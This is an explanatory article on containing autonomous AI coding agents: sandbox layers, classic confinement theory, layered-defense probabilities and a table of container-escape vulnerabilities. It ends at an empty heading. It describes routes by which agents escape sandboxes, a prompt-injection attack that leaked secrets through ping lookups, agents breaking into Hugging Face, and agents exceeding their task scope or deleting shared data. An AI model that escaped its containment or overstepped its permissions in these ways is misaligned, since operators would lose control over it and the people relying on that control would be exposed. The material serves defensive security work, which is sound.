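# Software complexity and the containment of autonomous AI agents

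## The software layers around an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by running commands and using tools over many steps. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a project's files, edit them, install other people's software and run programs, often without a person checking each step. Many operators therefore run agents inside a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the code inside it can reach. A sandbox usually consists of many separate pieces of software, including parts of the operating system, programs that start and place containers, network filters and cloud permissions. Different people wrote these pieces, mostly before agents existed. Each additional piece is another place for a mistake, which raises the question of whether sandboxes built this way will inevitably let agents reach things they shouldn't.

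*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, separates the question of what the software around a model lets it do from the question of what the model can be persuaded to say or decide. A well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing limits its actions, and hijacking a model achieves nothing if the surrounding system blocks the actions that follow. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, cites about twenty existing products and reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run none of them.

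Human approval, the other common safeguard, is declining. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier screens the agent's actions in place of most user approvals. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on most plans from August 14, 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Codex also has an optional automatic reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it examines only actions that already need approval, such as requests to leave the sandbox. Actions that stay inside run without further review, so the sandbox's boundary also determines which actions are reviewed.

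### From a command to the kernel

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a package (a bundle of reusable code) and run a project's tests. The model typically runs on its provider's servers and produces a command as text. A program around the model executes that command, which starts a process, a running program with its own memory. The process can do arithmetic by itself, but to open a file, start another program or send data over the network, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls every program's access to hardware, memory and files. It checks whether the process has permission, then carries out the request or rejects it.

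Installing a package can also run scripts that the package's author supplied. By the time the tests start, the machine may have run code that neither the user nor the agent has read.

Few deployments have every layer in the table below, but a large company's agent platform could easily have most of them.

| Layer | What it separates | Who usually configures it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | One program's memory from another's | The operating system, by default |
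| Kernel, through system calls | Programs from hardware and from files they have no right to | Whoever installs and updates the host machine |
| Container | One group of processes from the rest of the machine | Whoever writes the launch settings, on top of the software's defaults |
| Container runtime | Nothing by itself; it sets up the container's boundary | The host's administrator |
| Virtual machine | A guest kernel from the host's kernel | The cloud provider or platform operator |
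| Orchestrator | Different teams' containers from each other and from the cluster's controls | The cluster's administrator |
| Package mirror | Approved packages from everything else on offer | The organization that runs the mirror |
| Network gateway | The sandbox from destinations outside a permitted list | The platform operator, often together with the user |
| Cloud identity | Storage, databases and machines from programs without permission | The cloud account's administrators |

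### How Linux builds a container

A draft of the *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US standards agency, defined containers as a form of operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. In practice, a container is a group of processes that have a restricted view of a machine and share its kernel with everything else on it. Linux has no single feature that creates a container, so container software combines several kernel features, relying mainly on four.

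Namespaces control what processes can see. A namespace makes a machine-wide resource appear to a group of processes as their own. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, which cover mounted filesystems, process numbers, network devices and ports, user and group identities, hostnames, some channels for messages between processes, two kinds of clock, and the root of the control-group hierarchy. Inside its namespaces, the package installer sees its own file tree and a process list that leaves out the host's other programs. Some resources have no namespace. Docker, which makes a widely used container system, gives the kernel's store of cryptographic keys and the machine's date and time as examples, and its default settings block the system calls that would act on them.

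Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and similar resources a set of processes can use. They stop a runaway test from using them all up, but Docker states that control groups play no part in preventing one container from reaching another's data.

Traditional Unix systems let root, the administrator account, bypass every permission check in the kernel. Since version 2.2, Linux has split that power into units called capabilities, which an administrator can grant one at a time. A web server can then open a reserved network port without also gaining the right to load code into the kernel. Docker grants new containers only a short list of capabilities. The division is uneven, though. CAP_SYS_ADMIN alone covers operations from mounting filesystems to administering device drivers, and Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* says that people could plausibly call it "the new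 root". A container that holds it has much of the power that capabilities were meant to restrict.

System-call filters, called seccomp on Linux, limit which requests a process may make to the kernel. Docker's default filter allows only the calls on a list, but the list is long. The filter disables around 44 of more than 300 calls, and Docker describes it as "moderately protective". Docker blocks one call because it caused an old container breakout, and a family of calls for fast input and output because attackers could use flaws in them to escape. A filter of this kind reduces the amount of kernel code that a container can reach, but it doesn't fix flaws in the code that remains reachable.

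These features overlap, which is the best reason to have several. Docker, for example, withholds the capability needed to mount a filesystem, and the system-call filter also blocks mounting, so one careless setting does not necessarily allow it. But protections can also interfere with each other. On Linux, Codex confines its commands with namespaces and seccomp even when there is no container. If a user runs Codex inside a Docker container whose settings forbid the operations this sandbox needs, the sandbox may fail. OpenAI then advises users to set up the isolation they need in the container and turn off Codex's own sandbox. The isolation then depends on the user configuring the container correctly.

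### Sharing a kernel and having one's own

A virtual machine gives its workload a separate kernel, which handles the package installer's system calls. An attacker who takes over this guest kernel still controls only the guest. To reach the host, the attacker must also get through the hypervisor, which isolates the guest's memory and processor use from the host's, or the virtual machine monitor, which simulates the guest's disks and network cards. In a container, the installer's system calls go to the same kernel that protects the host and every neighboring container, so a single exploitable flaw in that kernel can be enough for an escape, as Podala Narasimha (2026) stresses in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a proposed security design for agents on Kubernetes.

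AWS and Docker differ on how secure containers are. AWS's November 2025 bulletin *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* states that the company "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to isolate customers from each other. Docker calls its containers "by default, quite secure", especially when the processes inside run without root privileges. The difference is probably due to who shares the hardware. AWS must assume that strangers on the same machine are hostile, while many Docker users run their own applications side by side. An agent that installs unread code from the internet is closer to AWS's situation.

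A separate kernel does not protect the host's files if the operator shares them with the guest, and Docker's documentation points out that nothing prevents an administrator from sharing the host's entire filesystem with a virtual machine. Some designs fall between containers and virtual machines, such as gVisor, which answers a container's system calls in an ordinary program, and Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine monitor. *SideKernel* adds a category in which a language runtime such as WebAssembly provides the boundary.

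Layers can also nest. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, each hosted Claude Code session gets its own virtual machine with about four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory, and the agent can start Docker containers inside it. OpenAI describes Codex's cloud sandboxes as isolated containers. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated compute, such as virtual machines, for developers who run agents on their own infrastructure.

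### Runtimes and orchestrators

The container runtime is the program that creates the namespaces, applies the limits and starts the first process. The most common one is runc, which SecurityWeek describes as the low-level tool that Docker, Kubernetes and other platforms use to create and run containers. Docker's daemon, a permanent background service that normally runs as root, takes requests from users. Anyone who can send it commands can start a container with the host's whole filesystem attached and change that filesystem without restriction. Access to the daemon's control socket, the local channel on which it takes commands, therefore gives control of the host.

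An orchestrator decides which machine runs which container. In Kubernetes, the main example, all changes pass through a central server, and each workload acts under a service account with its own permissions. Kubernetes can place a token for that account inside the container, so Podala Narasimha advises administrators to turn this off for sandboxes that run generated code. The basic permission rules can allow an agent to change how many copies of a service are running, but they cannot also forbid it to set the number to zero. That requires an additional policy layer that inspects the content of each request. Podala Narasimha calls the available controls rich but fragmented and arranges them in a seven-layer design, but does not measure how well it resists attack.

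### Packages, outgoing traffic and cloud identity

The installer now has to fetch the package, either from a public registry such as PyPI, which serves Python packages, or from a mirror, a copy that an organization keeps for its own use. Either way, the request is egress, which means network traffic leaving the environment. A gateway or proxy inspects egress and passes it on if the destination is on a permitted list. Podala Narasimha recommends blocking all egress first and then permitting destinations by name, because rules based on numerical addresses break when an outside service changes its address.

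Anthropic and OpenAI handle this step differently. A new Claude Code cloud environment lets the agent reach package registries and other listed domains throughout the session, through a proxy that Anthropic runs. The user can narrow or widen the list, or write a setup script that installs software before the agent starts. Anthropic saves the disk after the script finishes and reuses the copy for roughly seven days, so a bad package installed by the script would also be present in later sessions. The domain list does not apply to GitHub traffic, which takes a separate route.

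OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex's cloud version runs setup scripts with full internet access, then runs the agent offline unless the user has chosen otherwise. Codex also removes configured secrets before the agent starts. In the example, a setup script would do the download and the agent would only run the tests. This is less convenient, because an offline agent that discovers a missing package halfway through cannot fetch it.

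If the tests need a database or a storage bucket, they also involve the last layer, cloud IAM (identity and access management), which is the set of rules for what each person or program may do in a cloud account. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer ways to exchange a Kubernetes service account for short-lived cloud credentials. A program with those credentials can act on resources far from the machine it runs on, and the local kernel does not control what the cloud allows.

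Both companies offer ways to keep credentials from the agent. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the key to requests for approved destinations, so code inside never sees it. This prevents theft of the key, but the code can still make any request to which the proxy will attach it. Anthropic's GitHub proxy, for instance, rejects attempts to delete branches (parallel versions of a project's code) but does not limit which branches the agent may update. The user has to set that limit on GitHub.

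### The threat model

Conventional security tries to keep attackers from running code on a machine, but an agent's operator grants the agent that ability at the start. OpenAI notes that agent-generated code can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment. Containment then depends on how far the code can get from there. Podala Narasimha makes the strictest assumption, that after a successful attack on the agent, the attacker chooses every tool and every argument.

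Any such analysis still depends on a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Podala Narasimha trusts the Kubernetes control software, the machine's kernel and container runtime, the policy engines, the gateway and the identity provider, but not the model, anything it reads or any code it generates. Several of the trusted components are there only to confine the agent. A new control can stop an attack that the other layers would miss, but it also adds software that must work correctly.

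An agent may press against its sandbox for quite different reasons:

- A malicious agent pursues a goal of its own against its operator's wishes. It might plan ahead or conceal what it is doing.
- A hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page, a file or a tool's output. Researchers call this prompt injection.
- A task-driven agent wants only to finish the job. It may treat a blocked download as one more bug to work around, or delete a shared database that it takes for a test copy.

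Anthropic gave a similar list in a March 2026 engineering post, with overeager behavior and honest mistakes as separate causes. An agent can exceed its bounds even when it intends no harm. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took benign actions outside the scope of their task at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, and found that none of the surveyed papers on access control addressed the problem.

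The kernel cannot distinguish between these agents, because a given system call is the same whichever one makes it. They differ in how persistently they search for a way past restrictions and in which defenses work against them. Blocking outbound network traffic hinders a hijacked agent whose controller wants to steal data, but it does little to stop an agent from wrecking something it had permission to change.

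### Three ways out

An escape occurs when code inside a sandbox gains outside access that the sandbox was meant to block. One way to escape is to break the isolation mechanism by exploiting a programming error in the kernel, the runtime or the virtual machine monitor. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities gives each entry a CVE number, such as CVE-2025-31133 for one of the runc flaws in the AWS bulletin. Many entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the CVSS standard. The CVSS base score does not account for how a particular sandbox is set up, so a high score does not mean that every affected system is open to attack.

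A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before the software's maintainers know about it. Maintainers eventually learn of most flaws and fix them, but a fix protects a machine only after someone installs it. The patch gap is the time between a flaw's disclosure or repair and the installation of the fix. An agent in a sandbox with a long patch gap can use a publicly described flaw instead of having to discover a new one.

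An agent can also escape through a misconfiguration, where the isolation software works as designed but its settings mistakenly allow too much. For example, a container may have nearly all of root's capabilities or be able to reach Docker's control socket. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes test scenarios ranging from such misconfigurations to multi-step attacks on the kernel. A misconfiguration requires no flaw in anyone's code, and an operator who notices it can usually correct it the same day. Complexity still matters, though, because every additional layer brings settings that somebody has to understand.

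The remaining way out is to misuse a service that the agent is allowed to reach, which may require no programming error or obvious misconfiguration in the sandbox. Anthropic's default list of permitted domains has well over a hundred entries, because ordinary programming work draws on that many sites. It includes code-sharing sites and, through wildcards, all the addresses under amazonaws.com and googleapis.com, where outside customers can rent storage. The operator intends the agent to download packages from such hosts, not to upload a company's source code to a stranger's storage under the same domain, but a filter that checks only the destination's name cannot distinguish the two. A proxy that also inspects the content of requests might catch the upload, but a better kernel or hypervisor would not.

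## What theory says about complexity and confinement

Computer scientists worried about programs leaking data through permitted services long before AI agents existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants its answer without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. A hijacked agent is in much the same position as the borrowed program, since it needs the user's files to do its job and may be working for someone else.

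### Covert channels

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as the program writing the data to a file in its owner's directory or sending a message to another process. Others are much harder to spot. Suppose the operating system stops one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A confined program that can only read the file can then send a signal by opening and closing it, because an accomplice outside can test whether the file is in use. With three such files, one for the data and two for timing, the pair can transmit a stream of bits. The program can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and the accomplice can read the message from changes in the machine's speed.

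Lampson reserved the term covert channel for paths that nobody intended for transferring information, such as the changes in speed. Later usage is broader. A Multics Technical Bulletin, from the developers of the early time-sharing operating system Multics, also applies the term to shared storage. In its example, one process fills a system-wide table and another checks whether the table is full.

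Agents have already leaked data through a similar path. Claude Code used to ask for human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for ping, which tests whether another machine responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes an attack in which planted instructions made the agent leak secrets through the address lookups that ping triggers.

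Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, not even the operating system. This is sufficient, but Lampson admitted it was quite impractical. A weaker rule lets the program call others if they are either confined themselves or trusted not to leak. The operating system then has to be trustworthy, so somebody must list every channel through it and block each one. Lampson thought there were surprisingly many channels, but a finite number, and argued that blocking them was possible. But he doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

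Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity where blocking it is impractical. This protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a 256-bit cryptographic key takes a little over four minutes to leak, while a gigabyte of source code takes about 250 years. A covert channel carries only information, so it does not by itself let an agent delete a database or take over the host.

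### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the Air Force, treated a malicious user who already had the right to run programs on the machine as the main technical threat. An AI agent also starts with the right to run programs on its machine.

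Operating systems of that time had 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code had unrestricted access to the whole machine, so an error almost anywhere could defeat the protection. Anderson concluded that these systems were so large and complex that validating their design was virtually impossible, and that there was no practical way to check every path the code might take while running.

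The proposed alternative was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs against what its user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs, including when the operating system itself makes the request.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test it, so that they can be sure it is correct.

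The size condition directly links complexity to containment. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel does most of the checking, and a modern general-purpose kernel is far larger than the systems Anderson considered impossible to check. Anderson proposed moving the security-sensitive functions into a small core, called a security kernel, and leaving the rest of the operating system outside it.

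The requirement that the mechanism always run is just as demanding for agents. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a reference monitor may consist of several enforcement points, such as network proxies and tool gateways, as long as together they check every security-relevant action. A single unchecked path violates this requirement. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, gives leftover credentials and direct connections to tools as examples of such paths. Even if an operator verified the gateway's code perfectly, an agent could still use an old password to reach the database behind it without going through the gateway.

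### Fewer parts and fewer permissions

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, collected eight design principles, several of which apply to layered sandboxes. One of them, economy of mechanism, means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This is good advice for any software, but they gave a reason specific to security. Normal use reveals most bugs, because people complain when a feature stops working. Unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use because ordinary users do not try to go where they shouldn't. Somebody has to find these flaws by inspection, perhaps line by line, which is feasible only if there isn't too much to inspect.

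Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions needed for the job. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs to audit after a privilege is misused. A related principle, least common mechanism, means minimizing the parts that many users share and depend on, because every shared part is a potential information path between them. A package cache that serves hundreds of separately sandboxed agents is a modern example of such a part.

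Saltzer and Schroeder's list also includes separation of privilege, which can favor adding parts. Under this principle, a mechanism needs two keys to open, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so that no single accident or deception is enough to open the mechanism. A second barrier around an agent can have this benefit if the attacker must defeat both barriers. But a second barrier that runs with full privileges on the host, or shares an administrator's password with the first, may instead give the attacker a new way in.

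Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as a way to reduce the number and seriousness of flaws, because nobody knew how to build a system without any. They called security a negative requirement, since a system's designers must show that no unauthorized use can occur, which means anticipating every possible threat. By the time they wrote, penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all succeeded, including on systems whose designers had made security an important goal.

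Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents than to the programs of 1975. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the necessary permissions in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent is given its job in ordinary language, and that the job can change along the way. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent with no access to sensitive data may have authority to approve another agent's access. An administrator who reviews each permission separately could easily miss this.

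### When layers help and when they harm

The usual argument for layered defenses is that if each layer has a known probability of failing to stop an attack, and the failures are independent, the probability that the attack gets through every layer is the product of those probabilities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula and objects that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection each one adds.

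The probabilities in the following example are invented, and no one has measured them for a real sandbox. Each is the chance that a given attacker finds and exploits a flaw within some fixed period.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of a way out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three independent barriers, all of which must fail | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.000125 |
| Ten reachable services, any one of which is enough | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 0.40 |
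| Three barriers with a shared weakness that defeats all of them with probability 0.02 | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 | about 0.02 |
| The same, with a fourth independent barrier | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00000625 | about 0.02 |

The parts are equally reliable in the first two rows, but the results differ by a factor of about 3,200 because the attacker has to defeat every part in one case and any single part in the other. A network filter outside a virtual machine adds a barrier to an attack that needs both a kernel flaw and an internet connection. A new logging service, package cache or helper program that the agent can reach adds another target. Many additions add both barriers and targets, so the number of layers in a sandbox is a poor measure of its strength.

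The shared weakness might be a credential that opens every layer or a kernel that all three barriers rely on. It multiplies the original figure of 0.000125 by about 160. The fourth barrier then makes almost no difference, while halving the chance of the shared failure would nearly halve the total. An operator should probably separate credentials and kernels before buying another security product.

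The example assumes that the ten services fail independently, that the barriers have no flaws in common apart from the shared weakness, and that nobody notices the attack and stops it. Correlated failures would make escape through the barriers more likely and escape through the services less likely. If the same flaw made the three barriers always fail together, the chance of all three failing would be 0.05 instead of 0.000125. If the ten services likewise always failed together, the chance of at least one way out would fall from 0.40 to 0.05.

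### Why independence is hard to get

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, under instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million randomly generated cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case substantially more often than independence would predict, and on some cases eight failed together. Knight and Leveson's explanation was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people tend to make the same mistakes on those parts even when they work apart.

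This experiment concerned accidental errors in one small program, so it cannot be used to estimate the correlation for containers and virtual machines. It does show that using separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying the probabilities. Errors could be more correlated in AI-written software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that errors become more correlated across pairs of AI models as the models become more capable. A company that used similar models to write, review and test its sandbox might end up with the same flaws in every layer.

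Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, defended the use of probability against the objection that attacks are deliberate. The attacker's intent does not remove the defender's uncertainty about when the next new attack will succeed. But deliberate attacks differ from random faults because an attacker can look for the component whose failure would bring down the others, compare several routes and choose the easiest. A shared password or kernel is an attractive target because one success there replaces three. An input that triggers a software flaw once will also trigger it again under the same conditions until somebody fixes it, so the 0.05 in the example is not an independent probability for each attempt. Once one agent has found a working route, other agents with the same sandbox may be able to use it immediately.

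Littlewood and Strigini still considered diversity worthwhile. In the experiments they reviewed, systems that combined several different versions were on average much more reliable than single versions, though less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Designers can sometimes do better than independence by making each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. For an agent's sandbox, this favors combining a virtual machine with an outside network filter over using two system-call filters that protect the same kernel.

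### The 2017 containment guidelines

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) applied these ideas to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. They searched the public vulnerability catalogue and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They expected people to be able to fix the flaws that a human could find, but saw no reason to think that any of the products would withstand an intelligence greater than a human's.

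The guidelines therefore recommend combining dissimilar techniques, such as language-based restrictions, operating-system filters and virtual machines, so that the outer layers cannot be reached until the inner ones fail. Tripwires, monitors that shut the AI down when they detect an anomaly, would sit in the outer layers. An attacker who must break several layers without being noticed cannot keep trying indefinitely, which the multiplication does not take into account. The guidelines also warn that researchers may disable an inconvenient safeguard to get their work done.

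Babcock and colleagues graded containment by how much it burdens the people using it. Heavy containment might restrict the AI to a few yes-or-no answers or run it entirely under encryption. Medium containment includes specialized hardware and simulating a processor one instruction at a time. Light containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, and they thought it unlikely to suffice for a superintelligent system. Most agent sandboxes in commercial use would fall into the light category. Babcock and colleagues also thought that even disconnecting the machine from the internet would not protect the monitoring systems or the integrity of safety tests.

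The guidelines propose a design without building or testing it. The catalogue search is good evidence that individual products keep having flaws, but it does not measure how often a combination of products fails. Babcock and colleagues regarded containment as a temporary measure, meant to hold long enough for researchers to develop and test AI systems that would not need it.

### Three meanings of "inherently leaky"

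People who call sandboxes inherently leaky may mean that nobody could seal one, even in principle. Lampson's work on covert channels gives this claim some support where programs share hardware, and a useful agent also has a legitimate output in which it could hide information. A proof that every useful sandbox must have such a path would support the claim, as would measurements of channels that survive all known countermeasures. A proof that a particular design blocks a given kind of information flow would count against it. None of these classic works proves that an agent can always gain control of its host, which is a much stronger claim than that it can leak a few bits.

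The phrase can also mean that sandboxes are too large to verify, as Anderson argued of the operating systems of 1972. Such a sandbox might have no usable flaw, but nobody could know. Testing is of limited help. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires, and that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at those rates. The relevant evidence is how much of a real sandbox a mathematical proof can cover, and under which assumptions. Proofs exist for small kernels such as seL4, so not every isolation layer is too large to verify.

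A more modest claim is that sandboxes leak in normal use because people repair them late, configure them carelessly and grant overly broad permissions. Evidence on this claim can come from surveys of deployed systems, records of how long repairs take and controlled tests of agents. Incidents are also evidence, although they rarely show how many similar sandboxes held. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives roughly this explanation for the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A shared package service made outside requests on the agents' behalf and let supposedly isolated runs communicate, contrary to principles that researchers had published decades earlier. The paper concludes that these failures do not prove that containment is inherently ineffective, but it concedes that the principles are hard to apply when containment depends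 on large, general-purpose services.

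## The record of container escape vulnerabilities

The public vulnerability catalogue lists many more sandbox flaws now than when Babcock and colleagues searched it in 2017. The best-known container escapes exploit the runtime that builds the container, the kernel it shares with the host, or an add-on that gives it access to special hardware. Many require the attacker to supply an image, the package of files from which a container starts.

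| Layer | Flaw and date | What the attacker needs | Severity | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime (runc) | CVE-2019-5736, February 2019 | Root inside a container that the attacker supplied or had already altered | 8.6 | Docker 18.09.2 |
| Runtime (CRI-O) | CVE-2022-0811, March 2022 | Permission to start containers on the cluster | 8.8 | CRI-O 1.23.2 |
| Runtime (runc) | CVE-2024-21626, January 2024 | A malicious image, or a new command started in a container the attacker controls | 8.6 | runc 1.1.12 |
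| Runtime (runc) | CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881, November 2025 | A container with custom mount settings, for example from an untrusted build file | 7.3 each | runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| Kernel | Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), October 2016 | Any program on the machine | High | Linux 4.8.3 |
| Kernel | CVE-2022-0185, January 2022 | The CAP_SYS_ADMIN capability, if only in a namespace of the attacker's own | 8.4 | Linux 5.16.2 |
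| Kernel | CVE-2022-0492, February 2022 | A container without the usual extra protections, on a host with version 1 of control groups | 7.8 | Linux updates of February 2022 |
| Kernel | Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), March 2022 | Any program on the machine | 7.8 | Linux 5.16.11 |
| Kernel | Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), April 2026 | Any program on the machine | 7.8 | Linux 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | CVE-2024-0132, September 2024 | A malicious image | 9.0 | Toolkit 1.16.2 |
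| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | CVE-2025-23359, February 2025 | A malicious image | 8.3 | Toolkit 1.17.4 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | CVE-2025-23266 and CVE-2025-23267, July 2025 | A malicious image | 9.0 and 8.5 | Toolkit 1.17.8 |

Linux maintainers usually fix several older branches too, so the kernel versions in the last column are only examples. The scores for the November 2025 flaws use a newer version of CVSS than the 2024 runc score, so small differences in score mean little.

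### The container runtime

runc has high privileges on the host while it builds a container, because it has to attach filesystems, create devices and apply restrictions. An attacker who can influence a file that runc handles during this work may be able to turn those privileges against the host.

The 2019 flaw let a process with root privileges in a container overwrite the runc program on the host and so gain root privileges there. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2019-5736* (2019), attributes it to mishandling of a file descriptor, the handle a running program uses for an open file. A mistake with file descriptors also caused the 2024 flaw. According to Launchpad's *CVE 2024-21626*, runc leaked an open file descriptor, so a new process in the container could start in a directory on the host. Sarai (2024), in *runc: CVE-2024-21626*, announced the flaw for runc's maintainers on January 31 and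 released the fix the same day, two weeks after warning software vendors.

The three flaws of November 2025 involve special files through which Linux exposes kernel settings. Some of these settings affect the whole host, so runc covers their files before the container starts. Sarai (2025) explains in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that an attacker who replaced the cover with a link could make runc give the container write access to such a setting (CVE-2025-31133). CVE-2025-52565 is a similar error in how runc sets up the container's console, and CVE-2025-52881 lets an attacker redirect runc's own writes. Any of the three can lead to full control of the host, and fixing them took more than 20 patches.

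CRI-O, a runtime made for Kubernetes, had a different problem in 2022. Kubernetes lets users adjust a few kernel settings for their own containers, but CRI-O did not properly check the values they supplied. A user with permission to start a container could therefore change other settings on the host, including one that could be used to run code as root.

### The shared kernel

Attackers usually need less help from the operator to exploit a kernel flaw, because their code only has to run on the machine and make system calls. Dirty Pipe, Copy Fail and a related attack called Dirty Frag let a program alter data it only had permission to read. They do this through the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of files in memory. Containers on one host share this cache, so a change made from one container can affect a program running on the host or in another container.

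Copy Fail lets an unprivileged user write four bytes of their choice into the cached copy of any readable file, according to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). The file on disk doesn't change, so integrity checks can miss the alteration, according to CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports. The flaw had been in Linux since 2017. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that the security firm Theori found it after about an hour of scanning with an AI tool. Within days of the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to The Hacker News (2026).

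Many administrators responded by disabling the kernel component that contained the flaw. Dirty Frag, which a researcher disclosed on May 7, 2026, combines two flaws in other components. It therefore works even on machines with that workaround, according to the University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag")*.

More kernel flaws followed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has 13 entries for 2026, with public demonstration code for 12 of them. One entry concerns virtual machines instead of containers. A flaw that gives a user root access does not automatically let them escape a container, because the container's restrictions apply to root too. The attacker must also be able to affect something outside the container, as Copy Fail allows through the page cache.

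The 2022 flaws show that overlapping protections can stop container escapes. CVE-2022-0185 was a memory error in code that processes filesystem options, and CVE-2022-0492 was a missing permission check in control groups. Unit 42 (2022), a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted CVE-2022-0492 as the third kernel flaw in a few months that allowed container escapes. In all three cases, the escape was stopped by a system-call filter together with AppArmor or SELinux, which are parts of Linux that restrict the files and operations each program may use. These protections run in the same kernel as the flaws, so they could work only if the attacker was unable to reach the faulty code or use it fully.

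### Add-ons for graphics processors

AI workloads often need graphics processors, which an ordinary container cannot use. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs with the host's privileges and adds the necessary device files and software libraries to the container before it starts. The toolkit handles the same untrusted files as runc, and its developers made similar mistakes. CVE-2024-0132 let a malicious image access the host's filesystem. NVIDIA's fix was incomplete and could be bypassed (CVE-2025-23359).

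*Bulkhead* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of such add-ons may overlook checks that container isolation depends on. An operator whose containers don't use graphics processors can avoid these flaws by leaving out the toolkit. That may not be practical for a company that runs AI models and agents on the same machines.

### Privileged programs and untrusted files

Fan and colleagues collected 47 container flaws from 2017 to 2026 in which a privileged program on the host follows a file path that a container can influence. Nine are in runc, six in the NVIDIA toolkit and five in the container tool Podman. In 31 of the 47, the error occurs while the host is preparing the container's files and devices, before the container's first process starts.

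These flaws have two main causes. The privileged program may follow a link without checking that it leads inside the container. Or it may check the path correctly but then look it up again, which gives the attacker time to swap in a link. The host kernel does not stop either one, because the privileged program is allowed to open the file.

Such errors are hard to find by reading code. Docker uses the same routine to copy within a container and across the boundary between a container and the host. The routine is harmless within a container but dangerous across that boundary, so a reviewer has to know which program is calling it, with which privileges and from which view of the filesystem. Fan and colleagues gave an AI model this context along with patterns from earlier flaws, and it found 20 previously unknown flaws in 18 of the 82 container-related projects they tested. An earlier proposal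 to enforce the boundary in the kernel would have required intrusive changes, and Linux did not adopt it.

The list also includes eight flaws in agent software, such as the OpenClaw agent and the Daytona sandbox service. Seven of them are from 2026, nearly half of that year's 15 entries. Some new features in these products, such as syncing an agent's working directory with a folder on the host, repeat an old error.

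Separate development offered little protection. Sarai described the November 2025 runc flaws as easy mistakes to make and contacted the developers of other runtimes, two of which, youki and crun, had similar flaws. An operator who switched from runc to crun would still have had much the same weakness. Knight and Leveson's experiment also found similar faults in separately written programs.

### Repairs that did not hold

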